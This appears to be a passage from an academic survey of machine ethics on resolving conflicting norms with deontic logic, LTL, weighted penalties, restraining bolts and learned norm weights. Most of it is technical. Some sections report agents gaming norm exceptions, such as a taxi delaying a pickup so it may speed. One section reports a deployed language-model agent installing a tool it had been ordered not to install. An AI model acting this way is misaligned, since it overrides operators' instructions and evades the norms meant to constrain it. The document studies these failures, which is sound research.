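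The usual reply is that the rescuer's final duty is to save one twin or the other. Goble describes a general procedure that gives this result. It ranks the prima facie duties, breaking ties in every possible way. For each ranking, it goes down the list and adopts every duty that is compatible with those already adopted. The final duty is whatever all the resulting sets require. Suppose an envoy has missions to Amsterdam, Barcelona, Cairo and Dublin. The first three are equally important, and she can carry out only one of them. Dublin is more important and is compatible with Amsterdam or Barcelona, but not with Cairo. Of the six ways to break the ties, some give the set of Dublin and Amsterdam, and the others give Dublin and Barcelona. She must therefore go to Dublin, and to either Amsterdam or Barcelona.

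Defenders of real moral dilemmas think this leaves something out. Williams pointed out that when two beliefs conflict, learning that one is true shows that the other is false, but deciding to keep one obligation does not show that the other was a mistake. A person who acts for the best may still reasonably regret what was left undone. On this view, the rescuer had a duty to save each twin and inevitably failed in one of those duties. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues instead that the only obligation in an insoluble conflict is to satisfy one or the other of the prima facie obligations.

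Regret seems to be weak evidence for dilemmas. Ross could explain it without them, because even an outweighed duty can leave something to make up for. The case of the twins is better evidence, since it would be arbitrary to say that the rescuer ought to save one in particular. But the arbitrariness equally supports Brink's view that she has no final duty to save either in particular and the view that she has a duty to save each. The dispute hardly affects what she should do, because both sides would tell her to save one twin. It matters more to whether she should afterwards apologise for a wrong or express sorrow for a loss.

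Neither side gives an agent much help with uncertainty. Ross offered no formula for weighing duties, and it is unclear how to compare the certainty of breaking a promise with a 1% chance that someone is injured. Marcus did argue that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that they face fewer conflicts later. For a household robot, this would mean charging its battery in the morning and asking about phone calls before it agrees to a cleaning schedule.

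### Obligations as defaults

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) makes the idea of competing duties more precise by using defaults, which are rules that support a conclusion unless something overrides them. One default might be "if someone is on the phone, be quiet", and a higher-priority default might be "if there is smoke, sound the alarm". A robot that has detected only a phone call concludes that it ought to be quiet. If it then detects smoke, it withdraws that conclusion because the higher-priority default supports the opposite. In standard deontic logic, by contrast, new information can add conclusions but never remove any.

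If two conflicting defaults have equal priority, they support two different sets of conclusions, each consistent in itself. Horty develops two readings of this formal structure, one for each philosophical position. The first treats something as obligatory if it appears in at least one of the sets, which allows real dilemmas but avoids explosion because one never combines conclusions from different sets. The second treats something as obligatory only if it follows from every set, which gives Brink's answer.

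Defaults are a natural way to represent exceptions, but a default applies only if its condition is met. A robot that estimates a 20% chance of smoke can't decide from the priorities between rules alone whether to sound the alarm. It also needs to compare how bad a false alarm would be with how bad a late one would be. Priorities determine which duty takes precedence when both apply, but not how much risk of breaking the stronger duty is acceptable to keep the weaker one.

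### Duties that arise from a violation

Some norms apply only after an agent has broken another norm. For example, someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and the standard puzzle about them comes from Roderick Chisholm (1963).

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
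3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". A natural translation into standard deontic logic is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The first two imply that Jones ought to tell them he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Since nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden in this logic, the statements contradict each other. Translating the third statement as O(¬g → ¬t) avoids the contradiction but makes the statement redundant, because it then follows from Og by inheritance. Translating the second as g → Ot makes it redundant too, because it then follows from ¬g.

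Standard deontic logic treats whatever holds in every ideal situation as obligatory. In an ideal situation Jones goes, so the logic doesn't specify what he should do if he stays at home. Taking time into account helps in this example. While Jones can still go, he ought to do so and to tell the neighbours that he is coming, but once he has missed the last bus, he ought not to tell them this.

Time does not help with every such case. In James Forrester's "gentle murder" paradox, which Neufeld discusses, one ought not to murder, but if one does, one ought to do it gently, and both duties concern the same act at the same moment. Neufeld also separates two kinds of contrary-to-duty obligation that an agent should treat differently. Some compensate for the original violation, as when a legal payment settles the matter, so an agent could break the first rule as often as it was willing to pay. Others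 only make a bad situation less bad. Murdering gently does not make up for the murder, so an agent should do it only if it somehow cannot avoid murder.

### Why LTL is not a full logic of obligation

LTL describes the histories that comply with a norm but has no symbol for obligation. Neufeld proves that one cannot define a symbol O in LTL such that O(p, q) both states that p is obligatory when q holds and is true of exactly the histories that comply with this obligation. If there were such a symbol, O(p, q) would be true of any history that complies. Its negation would state that p is not obligatory. This is a permission, which nobody can violate, so the same history would comply with the negation too. The negation would then also be true of that history, which is a contradiction.

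The proof equates compliance with truth even for the negated statement, so it rules out only using the same LTL formula both to state that a norm is in force and to test whether an agent has kept it. A formula can still be used just to test compliance, which is how Kasenberg and Scheutz use LTL. Neufeld also gives an algorithm that turns a set of norms, including exceptions and priorities, into an LTL formula describing the histories that comply with them. The algorithm checks every combination of basic facts, about a million for 20 facts, so it suits small environments.

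Contrary-to-duty obligations cause trouble even for this modest use. In Neufeld's example, a merchant carries wood and ore to market through a forest with bandits. The merchant must not enter dangerous areas, but if attacked in one, must negotiate by unloading goods as a bribe. A formula for full compliance requires the merchant never to enter a dangerous area. Adding the duty to negotiate changes nothing, because a merchant who complies fully never gets attacked there. If the only road to market runs through a dangerous area, every journey violates the formula, and the formula does not rank bribing the bandits above fighting them. A weaker formula could accept any history in which the merchant negotiates when attacked, but it would also allow the merchant to take the dangerous road for convenience.

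The merchant needs a ranking, with safe journeys best, dangerous journeys with negotiation second, and dangerous journeys without it last. A single LTL formula can only divide histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it doesn't measure how badly an agent has done. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method adds such a measure from outside the logic by giving each norm its own formula and its own penalty. If entering a dangerous area has one penalty and failing to negotiate there has another, adding the penalties produces the merchant's ranking. Neufeld's conclusion that the method cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations either therefore seems too strong.

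### Rules, learning and hybrids in machine ethics

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sorted designs for ethical machines into two broad groups. In top-down designs, the designer starts from an ethical theory or a set of rules and works out how a machine could apply it. In bottom-up designs, the machine learns good behaviour from experience, much as a child might. Wallach and Allen expected that a capable moral agent would need to combine the two.

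Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known top-down design, and his story *Runaround* (1942) is about a norm conflict. As Neufeld recounts, a robot on Mercury receives a weakly worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Obeying orders normally takes priority over self-preservation, but this robot was expensive and has a stronger instruction to protect itself. The two laws balance, so the robot circles the selenium endlessly. This fault is realistic for an agent that re-weighs its duties at every step, because the case for retreat strengthens as the robot approaches the selenium and weakens as it moves away. An agent that compared whole plans would find that circling achieves nothing and still puts the robot at risk.

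Alcaraz observes that top-down methods allow reasoning about duties but often work poorly when the consequences of actions are unclear and no option keeps every rule. Bottom-up methods work better in these situations but leave people unsure which norm the machine will prioritize.

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson combined the two approaches in a system called MedEthEx (2006). They started with three prima facie duties in the style of Ross (to respect a patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good) and had the system learn which should take priority when they conflict. The system covered one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option was scored from −2 to +2 on how far it violated or satisfied each duty. From ethicists' verdicts on four cases, the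 system learned that the worker should try again if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a great benefit. This rule also gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14 possible cases.

The system learned a lot from four verdicts, though it helped that only 18 cases were possible. It also learned a rule that people can read and dispute, which is harder to get from weights inferred from behaviour. But the Andersons' method requires ethicists to agree and someone to assign the numbers that describe each option. The method also assumes that the effects of each option are known, whereas a real health worker may be unsure whether the patient is confused or how much good the treatment would do.

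A later system by the Andersons, EthEl, took some account of time. It reminded patients to take their medicine and decided when to notify a doctor about a refusal. The doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, so the duty to prevent harm grew as the hours passed. This improved on judging isolated cases. But EthEl followed a known schedule and compared its options at each moment. It did not plan ahead, for example by reminding a patient early because she usually refuses after dinner.

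More recent hybrids add a norm reasoner to an agent that learns by trial and error. Neufeld's "normative supervisor" uses a deontic logic with defaults and priorities. In one mode, it checks actions before the agent takes them and removes those that violate a norm. If every action violates a norm, it picks a lesser evil. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, ed. Villata, 2018) call making violations impossible "regimentation" and note that it greatly reduces an agent's autonomy. In a norm conflict, strict regimentation would leave the agent with no action it could take, so the supervisor needs the lesser-evil rule.

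Checking one action at a time misses actions that make a later violation unavoidable. In the supervisor's other mode, the agent receives a penalty for each violation during training, so it can learn to avoid such actions. Neufeld found both modes effective but flawed and recommends using them together. Even together, they cover only obligations that an agent must meet at every moment when they apply. Neufeld sets aside the common kind that an agent can meet later, such as going shopping when one's spouse asks.

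Alcaraz builds on Neufeld's work with a system in which several advisers, each representing a stakeholder such as the user or the police, exchange arguments about whether a norm applies. A learning agent then tries to satisfy the norms found to apply. While developing the system, Alcaraz identified a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which the agent games the norms instead of following them. For example, if speeding is permissible with a medical emergency on board, an agent in a hurry could learn to seek out a sick passenger so that it can speed without breaking a norm. Any exception that depends on circumstances may give a planning agent a reason to bring those circumstances about. To prevent this, the agent must also consider whether it had a legitimate reason to enter the situation in which the exception applies.

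## Choosing an action when norms conflict

If an agent cannot keep all its norms, the probability of keeping them all is zero under every policy. This probability can't guide the agent's choice, because it is the same for a robot that vacuums all day as for one that lets its battery die in the hallway. In the paper that introduced the vacuum-cleaning robot, Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this problem by letting the robot suspend a norm for one step at a time, with a penalty.

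### Suspending a norm

Every norm has a formula and a positive weight that represents its importance. At each step the robot picks an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm leaves that step out of the history, as in the calculation of violation cost, but the robot pays the norm's weight instead of 1. The total cost is

Σ_t γᵗ Σ_i w_i · x_{i,t},

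where w_i is the weight of norm i, and x_{i,t} is 1 if the robot suspends that norm at step t and 0 otherwise. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total.

Most of the planning happens once, before the robot acts, in a product MDP that combines the environment with the automata of all the norms. The planner looks for groups of states in which the robot can remain forever while satisfying every formula, not counting the steps it accepts a penalty for skipping. It calculates the lowest expected penalty within each group, then works backwards to the states that lead there.

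While acting, the robot keeps revising its account of which norms it suspended and when. When someone greeted the robot at step 0 and it replied at step 2, leaving out the silent step gave the lowest penalty. If it replies only at step 3, with the same discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1, leaving out both silent steps gives a penalty of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, whereas leaving out the greeting gives a penalty of 1, so the robot now treats the greeting as the step it skipped.

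Comparing penalties in this way avoids deontic explosion. A suspended norm still matters, because the robot keeps incurring a penalty until it complies again. This is close to Ross's view that an outweighed duty keeps some moral force, although the robot will make amends only if someone gives it another norm that requires it to.

### The vacuum-cleaning cases

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in a simulated two-room home, using a discount factor of 0.99. The robot had up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), do not injure people or let them be injured (40,000), and do not talk to people while they are speaking (5).

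When the robot had only the cleaning norm, it could not comply fully because the human kept making messes and the battery kept running down. It vacuumed for as long as it could, then docked and recharged. This suspended the norm for a few steps but prevented a flat battery, which would have stopped the robot from cleaning permanently.

In the next case, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle would dry in three steps. The robot waited, and cleaned up any new mess in the other room in the meantime. In the case after that, the mess was broken glass, which would damage the robot and injure the human, who had a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step. The robot could not warn the human, so it vacuumed up the glass despite the damage.

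In the last case, the robot could give a warning, but the human was on the phone in the other room. Reaching the human took one step, after which there was a 0.8 probability that the call would still be going on. The robot interrupted the call and left the glass on the floor permanently.

| Case | Option | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait until it dries (chosen) | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701 |
| Puddle | Vacuum it | 200 |
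| Glass, no warning possible | Vacuum it (chosen) | 200 |
| Glass, no warning possible | Leave it for even one step | at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 |
| Glass, human on the phone | Warn the human and leave it (chosen) | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
| Glass, human on the phone | Vacuum it | 200 |

These are sensible decisions, but Kasenberg and Scheutz chose both the weights and the cases, and they did not compare their planner with any other. The results show that the planner can find the behaviour implied by the weights, including in an environment that involves chance. They do not show whether the weights are right, and someone has to supply those weights for the method to work.

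### A small change in the discount factor

Only 3.96 of the 103.96 in the phone case comes from the interruption. The other 100 is the price of leaving glass on the floor forever, since a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). If the discount factor is 0.995 instead of 0.99, the cost of the warning becomes

5 × 0.995 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98.

The penalty for vacuuming is still 200, so the robot would now let the human keep talking and damage itself removing the glass. The decision changes at a discount factor of about 0.9949, even though the importance given to clean floors, phone calls and robots stays the same.

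Even a carefully chosen discount factor depends on the length of a time step, which is arbitrary. If the designers split each step into two and want to discount at the same rate per minute as before, they need a factor of √0.99, or about 0.995. If they leave the weights alone, the robot changes its decision just because the steps are shorter. To prevent this, they would have to halve the weight for dirt, which lasts, but not the weight for damage, which happens once. Someone therefore has to decide, for every norm, whether its weight applies per minute or per offence.

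### Objections to weighted costs

The method measures how bad a violation is by how long it lasts. This suits noise and dirt but not lies, most of which take only a few seconds. A large weight can make up for a short duration, as it does for injuries. The method also ignores degree. "All rooms are clean" is equally false whether there is a crumb in one room or both rooms are filthy. In the phone case, the robot incurs a penalty of 1 at every step because of the glass, whatever else is on the floor, so it would have no reason to clean anything again. This problem could not appear in the simulation because the human in that case made no new messes. Giving each room its own cleaning norm would solve part of the problem but would require more norms.

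Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call the discounting of future wrongs debatable. With a factor of 0.99, an injury 528 steps from now carries a penalty of slightly less than 200, so the robot would let it happen to avoid damaging itself today. (This matters only if the robot has to act now. If it can still prevent the injury later, the penalty will grow as the injury approaches.) They consider two alternatives, but planning for a fixed number of steps is just as short-sighted, and minimising the average penalty per step gives no weight to violations that eventually stop. For tasks that end, Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations, which seems right, but a household robot's work has no obvious last step.

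Putting all norms on one scale has consequences that some people will find unacceptable. With these weights, a 0.5% risk of injuring someone counts as much as certain damage to the robot, so the robot would accept any smaller risk of injury to avoid that damage. One reply is that an agent acting under uncertainty has to accept some risk, and anyone who finds 1 in 200 too high can raise the weight on injury. Explicit weights at least let people see the trade-off and dispute it, but they still leave no room for the view that some harms should never be traded against damage to a robot.

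Weighting norms also penalizes every violation, including justified ones. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) holds that there is no reason to punish a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. Designers using Kasenberg and Scheutz's method could write this exception into the formula, but they would have to anticipate it.

The planner also needs all the transition probabilities. When there is glass and no warning has been given, large errors in these probabilities don't change the choice, because even one step's delay is worse than vacuuming unless the chance that the human walks in is below about 0.5%. The phone case is much more sensitive to errors, because it assumes that a warned human never steps on the glass. If the chance of stepping on it were more than roughly 1 in 400, vacuuming would be the better option.

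Finally, the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and 20 norms give more than a million, not counting the automata's memory settings. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to select the norms that are likely to matter. That may be the only practical option, but the household agents in NormAct often failed to notice which norms mattered.

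### Ranking norms instead of weighing them

Kasenberg and Scheutz begin by proposing a different method, in which the agent ranks its norms and uses weights only to choose between norms of equal rank. Under a strict, or lexicographic, ranking, the agent first finds the policies that best satisfy the highest norm, then keeps those that best satisfy the second, and continues down the ranking. If preventing injury ranks above keeping floors clean, no number of clean floors can outweigh an injury. The planner they built uses weights throughout, however, and they mention strict rankings again as future work.

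Under a strict ranking, the lower norms hardly ever affect the choice when outcomes are uncertain. If vacuuming up the glass were a billionth less likely to lead to an injury than giving a warning, the robot would have to vacuum, however much this damaged the robot. Most people would consider that too cautious. Weights have the opposite problem, because enough benefit under other norms can outweigh the violation of any norm. I doubt that either approach can work without some tolerance or threshold taken from the other.

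A ranking also resolves only the conflicts someone has included in it. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a rescue robot on its way to save John before a deadline, with another victim, Sheila, within reach. An agent that maximises rescues goes to Sheila and misses John's deadline. An agent that sticks to its task and respects a ban on crossing hazardous squares reaches John. An agent that combines the two kinds of reasoning avoids the hazards but still leaves its route to reach Sheila. The commitment to John would have to be a separate norm, because the duty to avoid hazards doesn't protect it.

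Some apparent conflicts need no ranking, because one norm is an exception to the other. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) presents SocialBot, a program that takes instructions in a restricted form of English. When a new instruction conflicts with an older one, SocialBot adds an exception to the older norm and leaves the rest in force. It answered every test query correctly, and the tests covered all the types of conflict its logic allows. This is a good way to handle a user who changes their mind, but it doesn't help in Ada's case, because she isn't mistaken about either the circus or the meeting.

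### Restraining bolts

In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It adds rewards to those a learning agent already receives for its task, to make the agent satisfy temporal-logic formulas. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, an agent with a restraining bolt can learn by trial and error without a model of its environment.

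Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding compliance backfires when a norm is conditional. An agent that must not cut wood when it is at a tree complies at every step it spends away from trees, so it earns the reward for doing nothing. In their experiments, the agent went round in circles to collect more. They also show with a small example that there may be no reward that works. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for compliance had to be above 103.1 to stop the agent from cutting wood, but below 60.0 to stop it from lingering among bandits to collect the reward.

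They penalise violations instead. Each norm has a formula for what counts as breaking it, and the agent receives a penalty whenever the formula becomes true. An exception gives a reward of the same size, which cancels the penalty. After a violation the automaton resets, so the agent still has a reason to avoid the next one.

They tested this on the merchant who carries wood and ore to market. With a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to negotiate during an attack, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it had to pass through, and avoided the second. A single LTL formula could not express this ranking of the two norms. In another test, the merchant could cut wood only if it was carrying none, and it cut wood only once. In a third, it had to reach the market before sunset and took a shorter, less profitable route.

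Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error. Their later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), computes them from a ranking. The program finds the policies that are best under some set of weights, identifies the one the ranking requires, and solves for the smallest penalties that make the agent prefer it.

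In the main test, the merchant had to reach the market by sunset and avoid dangerous areas, with the deadline taking priority. The only road to the market led through a dangerous area. When the merchant had only the norm against dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out. When it had both norms, it crossed that area but avoided a second one, even though the route through the second was more profitable.

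The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline was the more important norm. The deadline needs only a small penalty because the merchant already has an incentive to reach the market, where it makes money. The penalty for entering dangerous areas has to outweigh the profit from crossing them. A penalty in this system therefore measures how much pressure a norm needs in a particular environment, and is a poor guide to how much the norm matters. If trade collapsed, the merchant might well stay at home under the same penalties, and someone would have to compute new ones.

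The method can also switch norms on and off without retraining the agent from scratch. When a permission to cut wood took effect after 15 steps, the merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second, and then obeyed the ban again. The learned behaviour provably minimises violations in the order of the ranking, which Kasenberg and Scheutz's hand-picked weights cannot guarantee.

The other objections still apply to it, however. It minimises a discounted count of violations, so later violations still count for less. Computing two penalties for this small map took about two and a half hours. The computation also uses value iteration, which ordinarily needs the transition probabilities, so the designers may still need a model even though the agent can learn without one.

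Tulcan (2026) points out in *Built to Behave*, a thesis on the same technique, that no set of norms foresees every circumstance in which breaking one would be right. He adds a version of the technique that permits a violation when the values behind the norms justify it. This would cover the parent driving to hospital even if nobody had written an exception for emergencies, but the problem of ranking norms becomes one of ranking values.

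### The Pinocchio pipeline

In Alcaraz's system, advisers representing different stakeholders try to settle as much as possible by argument before the system counts violations. In its main example, a self-driving taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's adviser argues that taxis may stop briefly to pick people up, and the police's adviser answers that there is a parking space nearby. The system accepts an argument if every argument against it is defeated. Nobody counters the police's reply, so it defeats the exception and the ban applies. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If the taxi stops on the road anyway, the system records a violation.

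The taxi learns two estimates for each action, one of future violations and one of future reward. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then chooses the one with the highest reward. Alcaraz avoids subtracting violations from the reward because a large enough reward could then outweigh any violation. He also tests a more tolerant version. If three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20, the strict agent chooses the first, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 chooses the second.

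Both agents trained for two million steps in a grid world with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. In the basic version, the trained taxi broke no norms and scored 77 out of a possible 79. It also adapted when a simulated human sometimes cancelled an exception to the speed limit. On a map where a small piece of pavement blocked a short cut, the strict agent drove around the pavement, while the tolerant one drove across it, committing one violation for a higher reward.

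None of these tests involved a hard conflict between norms, since the taxi could always comply with all of them. The basic system only counts violations. If every available action breaks exactly one norm, the counts tie and the taxi takes the most profitable action. Alcaraz notes that designers could add weights or a ranking, but this would bring back the problems those methods have elsewhere.

One test showed norm avoidance, in which an agent deliberately creates the conditions that excuse it from a norm. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were allowed to speed. When waiting carried no penalty, the taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger so that it could drive fast.

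Alcaraz's remedy is to hold the agent responsible for an exception if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The agent then has a reason not to use the exception, even though using it is not a violation. He tested three versions of this remedy on six small problems. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is running late, which gives it a reason to fall behind schedule deliberately. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six problems, while agents using the three versions did so in four, five and all six. The most successful version excuses agents that had a good reason to bring about the exception, such as a household system that becomes entitled to buy electricity because it has shared its own with the neighbours.

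This is a promising start on a problem that neither weighted costs nor restraining bolts solves. But the six test problems were tiny and involved no chance, and Alcaraz himself decided which behaviour was correct, though he accepts that readers may disagree about the electricity.

### How language models settle conflicts

A language-model agent usually has instructions, some of which conflict, and priorities learned in training, rather than a list of weights for its norms. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared how ten models prioritized ten basic human values in an abstract questionnaire and in concrete conflicts. The priorities changed between the two settings. For a typical value, about eight of the ten models shifted in the same direction, and for tradition and benevolence all ten did. In concrete cases the models gave more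 weight to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand, and less to broad ideals.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that language models have structured priorities when values conflict, but that these priorities depend on how they are elicited. In one study, they shifted between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. The paper adds that most such studies compare values of the same kind, whereas an agent may have to choose between pursuing its assigned goal and avoiding a harm that the goal seems to require. So it would be unwise to rely on a model's own ranking of its norms, just as it was unwise to rely on models' predictions of their own conduct.

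Routine content can be enough to change which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool, with nothing in the system to fix which took priority. After someone forwarded it routine content that made the general instruction more salient, the agent asked for permission, then installed the tool without waiting for the answer. It later explained that the benefits were so high that this "surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order".

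This was a single incident, and a model's later explanation may not describe what caused its behaviour. Still, most people would say that a specific order to stop overrides general encouragement, and the agent had acknowledged the order. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's terms, it acted as if the weights depended on what it had read most recently. The paper lists the lack of a lasting policy check outside the model among the conditions that made the incident possible.

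*Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent with such a check. It sorts norms into 14 levels, with ethical norms above legal ones, professional norms further down and aesthetic ones at the bottom. The operator writes the agent's own norms, and the agent cannot change them while running. In a worked example, a user asks the agent to send a client a report that the operator has not reviewed. The check compares each norm behind the request with each of the agent's own. A legal requirement outranks the request, so the agent refuses.

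Forwarded content cannot reorder a list like this, which is an advantage over instructions in a prompt. But the level of a norm counts before its strength, so in the same example an ethical consideration marked as advisable overrides a professional duty marked as required. The outcome also depends on the operator having classed its own authority over reports as a legal matter. If the operator had classed it as professional, like the user's main request, that comparison would have produced no conflict, and the refusal would have needed another basis.

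## Learning the priority of norms from demonstrations

An agent needs priorities among its norms, whether it weighs them or ranks them. The designers of the vacuum-cleaning robot chose its weights by hand, but few people could say how many minutes of dirty floor are as bad as an interrupted phone call. People regularly settle such conflicts, though, so a learner can try to infer their priorities from their behaviour. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, adds that the observed behaviour may be a compromise between norms, so a method that looks for a single rule behind it may misinterpret it.

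### What a choice reveals

Suppose a household has a norm of keeping the floor clean and a norm of being quiet during phone calls. Someone vacuums while nobody is on the phone, which breaks neither norm. Anyone who gave both norms some weight would do the same, whichever they thought more important, so demonstrations like this provide no evidence about the ranking, however many are observed.

Suppose the phone rings while someone is vacuuming. Finishing the job would disturb the call for two minutes, and stopping would leave the floor dirty for ten minutes longer. If each norm has a weight per minute of violation, the penalty is 2w_quiet for finishing and 10w_clean for stopping. A person who stops must give quiet at least five times the weight of cleanliness, so quiet ranks higher. A person who finishes gives quiet at most five times the weight, and may still think it four times as important.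 A choice between conflicting norms therefore puts one bound on the ratio of their weights, and that bound depends on how long each violation would last. The inference also assumes that the person knew about the call and judged its length correctly.

### Inverse norm conflict resolution

In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) run their planning algorithm in reverse, starting from behaviour and looking for norm weights that would explain it. The learner already has the norms, written in LTL, and a full model of the environment. The weights cannot be negative, and they must sum to one because multiplying them all by the same positive number would not change any decision.

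1. It builds an observed policy, as in action-based scoring, by picking at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each product state.
2. It computes the expected violation cost of each action under the current weights. It then predicts that the demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), so cheaper actions are more likely.
3. It compares the two policies in each visited state using relative entropy, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), where P(a) is the observed probability of action a and Q(a) the predicted one.
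4. It adds up these differences over time, with discounting, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats.

If the demonstrator always goes north in some state and the predicted probability of north is 0.5, the relative entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If the predicted probability is 0.99, the relative entropy is 0.01. β controls how strictly the predicted demonstrator minimises cost. Kasenberg and Scheutz set it to 150, at which a cost lower by 0.01 makes an action about 4.5 times as likely. They do not predict the lowest-cost action with certainty because relative entropy is undefined if the demonstrator takes an action with a predicted probability of zero.

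### A grid with a good cell and a bad cell

The method was tested on a 3-by-3 grid. The agent starts at the bottom left, the good cell is at the top left, and the bad cell is directly between them. The two norms are to always be in the good cell (weight w₁) and to never be in the bad cell (weight w₂). A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

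| Ratio w₂/w₁ | Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.82 | Goes straight up, through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes through the centre cell | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes up the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Above 14 | Ignores the good cell and avoids the bad one | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

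The direct route takes two moves, the route through the centre four, and the route up the right-hand side six. Going through the centre adds about two steps away from the good cell and avoids one step in the bad cell, so the first threshold is near 2. The centre is next to the bad cell, so a stronger prohibition makes it worth going further round to avoid slipping into it. There is a last threshold because the good cell is also next to the bad one. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, an agent that tries to stay in the good cell slips down into the bad cell on one step in 15, and so spends about one step there for every 14 in the good cell. Once a step in the bad cell is more than about 14 times as bad as a step away from the good cell, the agent does better to give up on the good cell.

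The thresholds therefore depend on both the floor and the norms. If moves never failed, nobody would have a reason to take the longest route or abandon the good cell, and only the threshold near 2 would remain. The same demonstrator would then reveal much less about the weights.

For each kind of behaviour, Kasenberg and Scheutz generated ten demonstrations of ten steps each. They also gave the learner two "distraction" norms that the demonstrator did not have: always stay out of the good cell, and always be in the bad cell. In the first three cases, the learner gave the distractions almost no weight, and the policy its weights produced matched the demonstrator's in all nine cells. In the first case, this included the bottom-right cell, where the learner had never seen the demonstrator act.

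The learner did less well in the fourth case. It gave no weight to being in the good cell and a weight of 0.066 to the false norm of staying out of it. Its policy differed from the demonstrator's in four of the nine cells. From the bad cell, for example, the demonstrator would move up into the good cell, while the learner would move right. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low, and they found that higher values give better results but take longer. The demonstrations may also be part of the problem, because someone who avoids the good cell because of its neighbour acts much like someone who objects to the good cell itself. If the bad cell were removed, the demonstrator would go to the good cell, but the learner would still avoid it.

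### Ranges of weights

In the first case the true ratio was 1 and the recovered ratio was about 0.5. Kasenberg and Scheutz expected such differences, since the learner observes only the behaviour, and any ratio below 1.82 produces the same behaviour in this grid. The demonstrations therefore narrow the weights only to a range, much as they were consistent with several rules when the learner was looking for a single norm.

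The difference between the true and recovered weights can matter when the conflict changes. Suppose three bad cells, instead of one, lie in a column between the start and the good cell, and moves never fail. A detour through the next column still takes only two extra moves. Ignoring discounting, the penalty is 2w₁ for the detour and 3w₂ for the direct route. With the true weights, these penalties are 1 and 1.5, so the demonstrator takes the detour. With the recovered weights, they are about 1.34 and 1.00, so the learner would walk through all three bad cells and break the prohibition where the demonstrator would have kept it, even though the learner matched every demonstration.

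*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in a larger test. It splits the problem into two steps. The system first learns what each value means in practice from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. It then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives each value. Although these values are not norms, the second step is the same problem of finding weights.

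In a simulated fire with 1,200 possible states, firefighters balanced professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences, and the learner recovered the weights of these two values to within about 0.002. On a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, drivers balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the learner estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, but the learner ranked only 95% of 1,000 random pairs of routes as the driver did.

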